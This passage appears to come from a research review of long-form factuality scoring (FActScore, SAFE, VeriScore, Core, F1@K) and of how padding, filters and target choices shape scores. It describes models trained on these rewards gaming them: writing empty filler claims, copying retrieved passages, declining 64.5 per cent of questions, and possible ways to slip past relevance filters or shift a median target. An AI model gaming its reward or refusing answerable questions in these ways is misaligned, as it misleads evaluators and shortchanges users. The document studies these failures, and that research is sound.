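| NASA selected Collins as an astronaut in 1963 | 0.0005 | 7.6 |

Anyone who was the command module pilot was a pilot, so the set can contain only one of those two claims. All the other claims imply that Collins is a person, and that claim has no positive weight anyway. The best set is therefore the Apollo claim and the 1963 claim, with a total weight of 16.8, compared with 10.6 for the 1963 claim and "was a pilot". If every claim had the same weight, these two pairs would tie and the solver might keep the vaguer one.

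If the answer had the year wrong, precision would be 0.75 over all four claims but 0.5 over the two that Core keeps, because the easy claims would no longer raise the score.

The weights also discourage guessing by listing alternatives, but only if the extractor produces a claim that combines them. If it produces "the coin lands heads and tails" as well as "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails", Core keeps the combined claim because it is less probable than the product of the other two claims' probabilities. The text then scores 0 instead of 50 per cent.

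### What Core does to padded and ordinary answers

The table gives precision for Mistral's answers, in per cent, before and after Core.

| Questions and scorer | Ordinary | Obvious | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
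| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

Padded answers scored higher than ordinary ones in every row without Core. Adding Core greatly lowered their scores, and the score for GPT-2's obvious biographies fell from 82.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

Core lowered the scores of ordinary answers by less than five points, except in medicine, where they fell by twelve. Some drop is intended, because the claims Core removes are often the easiest to get right. But Jiang and colleagues judged Core by how scores changed and didn't ask people which claims it should have kept, so the larger drop in medicine could be a fair correction or a sign that Core discards useful claims.

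They also tested whether padding could hide errors. They took ordinary answers, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the padding models. Adding fewer than ten sentences was enough to give the damaged answers a higher FActScore than the originals. With Core applied, the damaged answers never scored higher than the originals.

These tests cover only precision. With F1@K, Core would also reduce the number of supported claims, from four to two in the Collins example if all four are true. A K based on unfiltered answers would then be too high, so benchmark designers would have to recalculate it from filtered claims.

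Surprise is also a poor guide to relevance. The address of the Shaolin Temple is very surprising given only that a humorist called Shaolin exists, so the biography that turned into an essay on the temple would keep most of its credit. Core's weight can include a yes-or-no judgement of each sentence's relevance, but that judgement is also hard to make.

### SAFE's relevance check and why VeriScore has none

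The SAFE paper justifies dropping irrelevant claims with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues left this relevance check out of VeriScore because they had never seen a model add such unrelated claims, and because SAFE's extra steps were slow, at 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4.

Their main objection was that the check removed good claims. They used SAFE to extract 211 claims from five texts, and the check dropped 11 per cent of them, or about 23. Of the dropped claims, 58 per cent were relevant. The rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or were not claims at all, and a better extractor would not have produced them.

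In one example, a user asked how the most beautiful castles looked when furnished. The reply recommended Castello Maniace in Sicily and said that it was built from 1232 to 1239. SAFE's check removed the date. Song and colleagues count this as a mistake because the claim points to a castle that partly answers the question. A stricter reader might agree with SAFE, since a building date doesn't describe the furniture.

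Twenty-three removed claims are a small sample, but omitting the check was reasonable for scoring the ordinary models of 2024. Omitting it is harder to defend when developers use VeriScore as a reward, because the trained models in the previous section behaved in a way that Song and colleagues had never seen. When asked about the artist Kubota Beisen, one of them wrote about Hokusai and other Japanese artists, and its precision term was 0.74.

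### An audit of a relevance filter

Amatya and colleagues restored a relevance check, with a language model as the filter. For the versions that gave long answers, including the untrained model, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests.

The filter also changed how the versions ranked on precision. On general requests, FactGRPO had the highest precision before filtering, at 62.4 per cent, but afterwards it tied for the lowest among the full-length versions, at 47.1 per cent. The difference from the untrained model after filtering was not statistically significant.

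The two authors who audited VeriScore's labels also judged the relevance of the same 300 claims. The sample drew equally from six model versions and was split evenly between supported and unsupported claims, and between claims the filter had kept and removed. For a biography, they counted any fact about the person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy as relevant, and facts mainly about a related person or place as irrelevant. When unsure, they chose "irrelevant".

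Where the annotators agreed, the filter was right for 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed. The rule for unsure cases favoured the filter, so the 55 per cent figure might have been lower under a neutral rule. The annotators also disagreed on 16 per cent of the claims, which limits how well any filter can do.

Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops in precision as upper limits. If 55 per cent of all removals were right, the true drops would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general requests. This correction is rough because the balanced sample does not reflect how often each type of claim occurs.

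Going by the same percentages, about 0.8 of the 1.4 supported claims that the filter removed from the untrained model's average biography would be filler and 0.6 would be relevant, while about 0.1 filler claims would get through. The filter would thus catch nearly nine filler claims in ten and wrongly discard about 6 per cent of the relevant ones, or about 10 per cent on general requests. But the catch rate is sensitive to small errors. If the filter were right for 97 per cent of the claims it kept instead of 99, it would catch only about seven filler claims in ten.

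### Duplicates and fragments

Relevance filters are not designed to catch repetition. In the biography where Amatya and colleagues found two nearly identical "community leader" claims, VeriScore accepted both. It also accepted a claim that the woman was an activist and rejected one about civil rights work in Mississippi, so precision over the four claims is 0.75. Counting the repeated claim once lowers precision to 0.67 and leaves one fewer fact to count towards the target.

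The bare song titles in the biography of Mindy Smith are a different problem because they are not statements. VeriScore rejected the sentence introducing the list but accepted all three titles, including "One Moment More". Removing duplicates would leave all three because they differ, and a relevance filter could reasonably keep them because they are about her work. The extractor therefore has to reject them. In the audit, both annotators judged 24 of the 300 claims not to be claims at all.

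Several recent scorers remove duplicates. *TriQua* (2026) counts repeated pieces of information once, which brought its total claim count for 157 ChatGPT biographies closer to the count from human annotations. *DecMetrics* (2025) groups claims when one follows from another and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. It is meant to grade claim extractors, but a benchmark could use the same grouping to count the distinct claims in an answer.

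A system could exploit the details of these rules. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a pipeline that filters claims for relevance and then for redundancy, but the redundancy step compares only claims from the same sentence, so it would not remove a fact repeated in the next sentence. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, compares claims across a whole document, but its instructions forbid merging a fact in the text with the same fact in a table. If such a benchmark rewarded the number of claims, a system could get many facts counted twice by adding a summary table.

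### Keeping only the important claims

A scorer could also rank claims by importance, not just check whether they are relevant. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, regardless of whether it was true. They then calculated precision over the vital claims alone. This method doesn't need the list of expected facts that *MAD-Fact* uses to set its weights.

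To test it, they took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model either falsify or delete the most important piece of information in each. An answer about the number of planets might say nine instead of eight and still list all eight correctly. For questions with a single answer, falsifying that answer lowered FActScore only from 82.6 to 76.6 per cent, but lowered precision over vital claims from 72.8 to 48.7 per cent. Deleting the answer hardly changed either score, because precision doesn't count missing information.

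Counting only vital claims would remove most filler from replies to such questions. The average reply had 22.4 claims, of which 4.3 were vital and 10.4 less important. In one example, the opening claim that something "is a song" was classed as less important.

The labels are less helpful for open questions, where benchmarks mostly use F1@K. The average answer had 29.0 claims, of which 11.3 were vital and 11.4 okay. Falsifying the key fact lowered precision over vital claims by 7.3 points, only slightly more than the 4.8-point drop in FActScore. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. Filtering claims by importance is therefore least reliable on open questions, which leave the most room for padding.

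### What should happen to a claim that the filter catches

A scorer can ignore a filler claim or count it as an error. SAFE and Core leave the filler claims they catch out of both S and T, so those claims don't lower the score, which gives systems a reason to add as much filler as they can.

Padding is risky when claims caught by the filter count as unsupported. The drops that Amatya and colleagues report are about the size they would be if irrelevant claims lost their credit but stayed in the total. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the target is 64. By the earlier formula, adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim has more than a 30/104, or 29 per cent, chance of earning credit. The filter would therefore have to catch at least 71 per cent of true filler to stop padding from raising the expected score. Once an answer with the same precision has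 reached the target, catching 25 per cent would be enough.

By the estimate above, the relevance filter would meet both requirements, though it would only narrowly meet the first if its error rate were slightly higher. However, the filter penalizes honest answers, because every relevant claim it wrongly removes also counts as an error.

### Training against a filter

That estimate comes from models that did not have to pass the filter. A model trained against the filter would produce more of whatever it misses. *Copying Is Not Grounding* has the best evidence on this, from models that answer questions using retrieved passages. When the share of supported sentences was the only reward, Llama 3.1 8B learned to write little besides "A film was made." and "A song was released." It earned 99.8 per cent of the possible reward, but the share of expected short answers in its replies fell from 35.2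 to 0.5 per cent.

Blocking one shortcut led to another. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the same reward, copied sentences from the passages. When the researchers penalized copying, it copied much less but declined to answer 64.5 per cent of the questions, up from 6.1 per cent before training. The share of its own supported sentences that were empty rose from 21.5 to 67.4 per cent.

The researchers call a sentence empty if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence. If someone asks about a song, for example, the checker accepts "The song was released" without seeing a passage. This test resembles Core's background list, but it uses the question as the background, so nobody has to write a list for each subject.

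Their own reward gives a sentence credit only if it is not copied, not empty and supported by the passages. It also compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for the same question. An empty sentence then ranks as low as an unsupported one, and training makes both less likely.

This reward cut the share of empty sentences in Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 27.9 to 13.3 per cent, averaged over five sets of questions. The number of supported sentences in the model's own words rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. Without the test for emptiness, 19.1 per cent of sentences were empty, and the error rate on one set of expert questions was twice as high.

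The researchers also checked whether the models had learned to evade the copying test, which counts a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more that match the passages. The share of the model's own sentences just below this limit, where a model evading the test might aim, fell from 11.3 per cent before training to 9.2 per cent after. In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12.

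This is good evidence that models trained against a filter do not always learn to evade it. But these models had at most 9 billion parameters, and retrieved passages kept them close to the subject. A model that writes a biography from memory, with its claims checked by web search, has far more room to stray from the subject. For example, the claim that Hokusai was a Japanese artist does not follow from a request for a biography of Kubota Beisen, so the test for emptiness would accept it. Only a relevance filter would catch it, and a larger model might learn to link such facts to Beisen well enough to pass that filter.

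Jiang and colleagues trained their models to imitate padding, not to get past Core. A model trained against Core would have an obvious way to game it, because the weights determine only which claims are kept, and every kept claim counts equally towards precision. A statement that someone was born in the twentieth century is slightly surprising, almost always easy to get right, and counts as much as a statement that they commanded a spacecraft. Core would drop the statement about the century if the answer also gave the date of birth, so a model could gain by leaving out the date whenever it was unsure of it.

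## Whether the choice of target changes who wins

Even if a filter removed all the filler, someone would still have to choose K, and that choice can decide which system scores higher. This can happen with the two hypothetical systems from earlier, where system A gives 38 supported claims out of 40 and system B gives 64 out of 80.

| Target K | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.974 | 0.889 |
| 40 | 0.950 | 0.889 |
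| 45 | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| 46 | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| 64 | 0.731 | 0.889 |
| 128 | 0.452 | 0.615 |

A wins up to a target of 45 and B wins from 46 upwards. Recall is capped at 1, so B, with 64 supported claims, scores 2 × 0.80/1.80, or 0.889, at any target K up to 64. A's recall starts to fall once K exceeds 38, and from there its score is 76/(40 + K), which equals 0.889 when K is 45.5.

This result depends on capping recall at 1. Without the cap, B would earn extra credit for going beyond the target, and the crossing point would drop to about 18.5. Two benchmarks with a target of 32 would therefore have different winners if only one of them capped recall.

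At very low targets every answer has full recall, so F1@K ranks systems by precision. At very high targets the score is close to 2S/K, so it ranks them by the number of supported claims. An answer that has both higher precision and more supported claims than another wins at every target. If one answer is more precise and the other has more supported claims, the lead changes exactly once as the target rises.

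### Published results at other targets

The reasoning and ordinary models compared in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* show both patterns. The next table gives rough scores calculated from each model's average precision and average number of supported claims.

| Model | F1@16 | F1@32 | F1@64 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
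| DeepSeek R1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

DeepSeek V3 has the highest precision and the most supported claims, so it comes first at every target. Qwen 2.5 drops from second at a target of 16 to last at 100, falling behind DeepSeek R1 at about 34 and QwQ at about 74. The order of Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 is therefore reversed between targets of 32 and 64, both of which researchers have used.

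The choice of target can also change which model wins. Among the versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the same researchers trained with different rewards, one scored highest at a target of 32 and another at 64. By the same rough calculation, the two leading versions swap places at a target of about 44.

Bang and colleagues list older figures from the 2024 comparison that introduced SAFE. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at both published targets, with 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku was the most precise model, at 92.8 per cent, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64. These averages imply that Haiku gave roughly 39 supported claims per answer and GPT-4 Turbo roughly 90. At a target below 40, the two models would have scored almost the same, at about 95 or 96.

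In Bang and colleagues' test, with K fixed at 32, GPT-4o had the highest precision and the highest recall of 13 models, so it would probably stay first if the target changed a little. Haiku was second on precision and fifth on F1@32. Part of that drop may be noise, since Haiku was only 1.5 points behind fourth place and the standard deviation of a model's F1 across runs averaged 1.2 points.

### Five training methods at five targets

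Amatya and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they scored the same answers at several targets. They calculated the median number of claims for five pools of systems and used each median as the target K. For biographies, the medians ranged from 5 to 29. The table shows how the scores changed. In it, FactGRPO refers to the first training run, which left out the relevance term.

| Method | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 23 | K = 29 |
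|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.382 | 0.347 |
| None | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| FLAME | 0.435 | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.353 | 0.326 |
| FactAlign | 0.427 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.342 | 0.315 |
| KnowRL | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.350 | 0.336 | 0.311 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score fell by 0.111 between the lowest target and the highest, even though its answers were the same. This drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst full-length methods at K = 20. Scores from papers that use different targets are therefore not comparable.

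The methods rank in the same order in every column. On general factual requests, where the medians ranged from 7 to 24, only KnowRL and FactAlign changed order. FactAlign led by 0.004 at the lowest target, KnowRL led by 0.001 at the next three, and they tied at the highest.

One way to measure this stability is to count the pairs of systems that keep their order. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) does this for a different kind of metric, in which k is the size of a neighbourhood, not a number of facts. When k changed, 94.4 per cent of pairs kept their order, and most of those that switched had similar scores. With reference targets of 20 for one of Amatya and colleagues' two sets of prompts and 18 for the other, 118 of 120 pairs keep their order at the other targets.

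This supports the defenders of F1@K, but the methods in the table are unusually alike. All start from the same model, and all but FAITH give 10 to 12 supported claims per biography. Systems that differ more can move further in the rankings when a metric's setting changes. In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), which compares programs that predict missing links in databases of facts, one program rose from fifth of six to first on one dataset.

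FactGRPO's lead over the untrained model might also disappear at a higher target. It shrinks from 0.032 at a K of 14 to 0.016 at 29. FactGRPO gives about 10.5 supported claims per biography and the untrained model gives 12.0, so the untrained model must overtake it once the target is high enough. If the lead kept shrinking at the rate it does between 23 and 29, it would reach zero at a target of about 40.

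A small change in K altered one of the study's conclusions. At a K of 20, FactGRPO's gain on biographies after the relevance check was the only significant one over the untrained model, excluding FAITH's very short answers. When Amatya and colleagues added one more FactGRPO run to the pool, the median used for K rose to 23 and the gain was no longer significant. The order of the methods stayed the same, apart from one tie on general requests.

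The advantage may still exist where it loses significance, since a small effect can fall on either side of the significance threshold. But if a paper had reported only one of the two targets, its readers would have concluded either that one method works or that none does, depending on which target it was.

### Changing the target by changing the pool

The median of 5 came from a pool of twelve systems, including five variants of FAITH, which answers in a few words. If every system answered the same questions, those five supplied five twelfths of the answers, nearly all with the lowest claim counts. The lower half of the pool then includes only about a seventh of the answers from the other seven systems.

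Amatya and colleagues had several FAITH variants because they were studying the method, not because they wanted to influence the target. But a developer could use several variants to influence it deliberately, and the low target did help FAITH. It scored 0.164 at a K of 5, compared with 0.049 at a K of 20, though it still came last by a wide margin.

In a closer contest, extra entries could change the winner. Suppose a leaderboard sets K to the median number of claims per answer across nine systems, which write 30, 34, 38, 40, 48, 55, 60, 80 and 90. System A writes 40 and system B writes 80. K is 48, and B beats A by 0.889 to 0.864. If A's developer enters two new systems that write 10 claims each, K falls to 40 and A beats B by 0.950 to 0.889, although neither system's answers have changed.

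B's developer could respond by entering two wordy systems, which would bring the median back to 48. A median protects against one extreme entry, because a system that writes 10,000 claims moves it no further than one that writes 60. Several entries from the same developer can still shift it, so an organizer would have to count only one system per developer.

### The evidence source matters more

The choice of evidence can change scores more than the choice of target. Amatya and colleagues used the same verifier to check the claims in the biographies twice, first with a web search and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that write long answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that its F1@20 would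 fall by more than half.

Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported, while the web search supported nearly everything Wikipedia did. A single article leaves out much of what is known about a person, and most of the claims that lost support were not shown to be false.

The ranking of the methods also changed. FactGRPO and FLAME were slightly less precise than the untrained model when checked against the web, but more precise when checked against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. Changing K cannot change how methods rank on precision, because precision is calculated without K.

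Searching within Wikipedia also introduces errors. Bang and colleagues, who use only Wikipedia, had people check 500 claims from their benchmark. For 15.4 per cent of the claims, the search had missed relevant evidence in Wikipedia. The extractor's output also varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims.

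A benchmark that publishes its target but not its evidence source therefore leaves out the more important setting. The target is easier to exploit, though, because a developer who knows K can work out how many claims to write, while one who knows that the checker uses Wikipedia learns only which kinds of facts are likely to pass.

### Fixing K in advance or for each question

The simplest remedy is to fix K before anyone submits a system. Developers then cannot move the target by adding entries, and researchers cannot choose a favourable target after seeing the results. At present, researchers have considerable freedom in setting K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that researchers choose, and published targets for long answers range from 11 to 178.

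Amatya et al. and Bang et al. both fix K in advance, but neither study tests what happens when developers tune their systems to that number. Under the incentive analysis, fixing K should not discourage such tuning, because a fixed number is easier to aim at than a median that moves with every new entry.

Setting K separately for each question should help more. The earlier biography that states all ten facts on record about an obscure person would score 1.0 instead of 0.56 with a target of 10, and adding a guess could only lower its score. For a famous politician, a higher target would give the system a reason to go beyond 26 easy facts.

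A developer could still train a system to predict the target from the question. That would do less harm than aiming at the same number for every question, since estimating how much there is to say about a subject is part of answering well. But filler would still raise the score of an answer below the target, unless the benchmark also specified which facts count.

*Beyond Precision* sets K in F1@K to the number of facts on the list drawn up for each question. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) adapts F1@K in a similar way, measuring precision and recall against the facts in a reference answer. A claim counts as supported only if that reference answer supports it, so off-topic filler earns no credit. Repetition could still be a problem if the scorer counts supported claims instead of covered facts, because two wordings of one fact would count twice.

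Both papers use their lists to measure models, and neither tests how a model would behave if trained on such a score. The closest evidence comes from the rubric experiments described earlier, where answers grew very long when the reward had no precision term, even though each question had its own list.

### Secret, random and averaged targets

An organizer could also keep K secret, draw it at random after developers have submitted their systems, or average the scores over several targets. All three create nearly the same incentive for a developer who wants the highest expected score. If K is equally likely to be 16, 32 or 64, the expected score is the average of the scores at those three targets. If K is secret, the developer has to average over whatever values seem likely.

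The next table shows the effect on A and B. Adding a guess raises A's expected score only if the guess's chance of being supported is above the value in the last column.

| Targets | A's average score | B's average score | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.731 | 0.889 | 37% |
| 32, 64 and 128 | 0.719 | 0.798 | 50% |
| 16, 32 and 64 | 0.893 | 0.889 | 70% |

At a single target of 64, A has a strong reason to guess. That reason is weaker when the average includes 16 and 32, which A has already passed, because guessing can lower the score at those targets and is unlikely to raise it. The best policy is then to become more selective as the answer passes each target, rather than to guess freely up to one number and stop. Below the lowest target, a system has as much reason to guess as before.

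The table also shows that the winner still depends on which targets are averaged. A is ahead with one set and B with the other, so the organizer has to justify a range of targets instead of a single number.

Averaging is better than a single random draw, which adds luck to the result. If an organizer drew one whole number K between 16 and 64 for the whole benchmark, A would win for 30 of the 49 possible values and B for the other 19. Drawing a new K for each question would make most of this luck cancel out over several hundred questions, but averaging avoids it altogether and takes almost no extra work.

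A more practical weakness of secrecy is that a published score can reveal the target. For an answer below the target, the F1 formula can be rearranged to give K = 2S/F1 − T. Suppose A's developer runs VeriScore on A's answers and finds that S is 38 and T is 40. A published score of 0.731 then gives a K of 64. If the published score is an average over many questions, the developer can try different values of K until one reproduces it. Differences between the organizer's and developer's runs of the extractor would make the estimate less accurate, but it might still be close enough to aim at. The organizer would therefore need a new K for each round, and developers could still guess the likely range from the length of ordinary answers.

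None of these remedies stops filler from raising a score. If A added 26 true but useless claims, its average score over targets of 16, 32 and 64 would rise from 0.893 to 0.985. This gain is smaller than at a single target of 64, but still far larger than A could get by correcting both of its errors.

Song and colleagues, Bang and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues all publish their targets, so their results cannot show how developers would respond to a secret or random one. Averaging Amatya and colleagues' five scores for each method does not change the ranking on biographies, but those models were not trained on an averaged score. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding one at a fixed K and the other at a K redrawn for each question. If the incentive analysis is right, the first copy's answers should cluster around the fixed K, and the second copy should add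 fewer doubtful claims just to reach a particular number.
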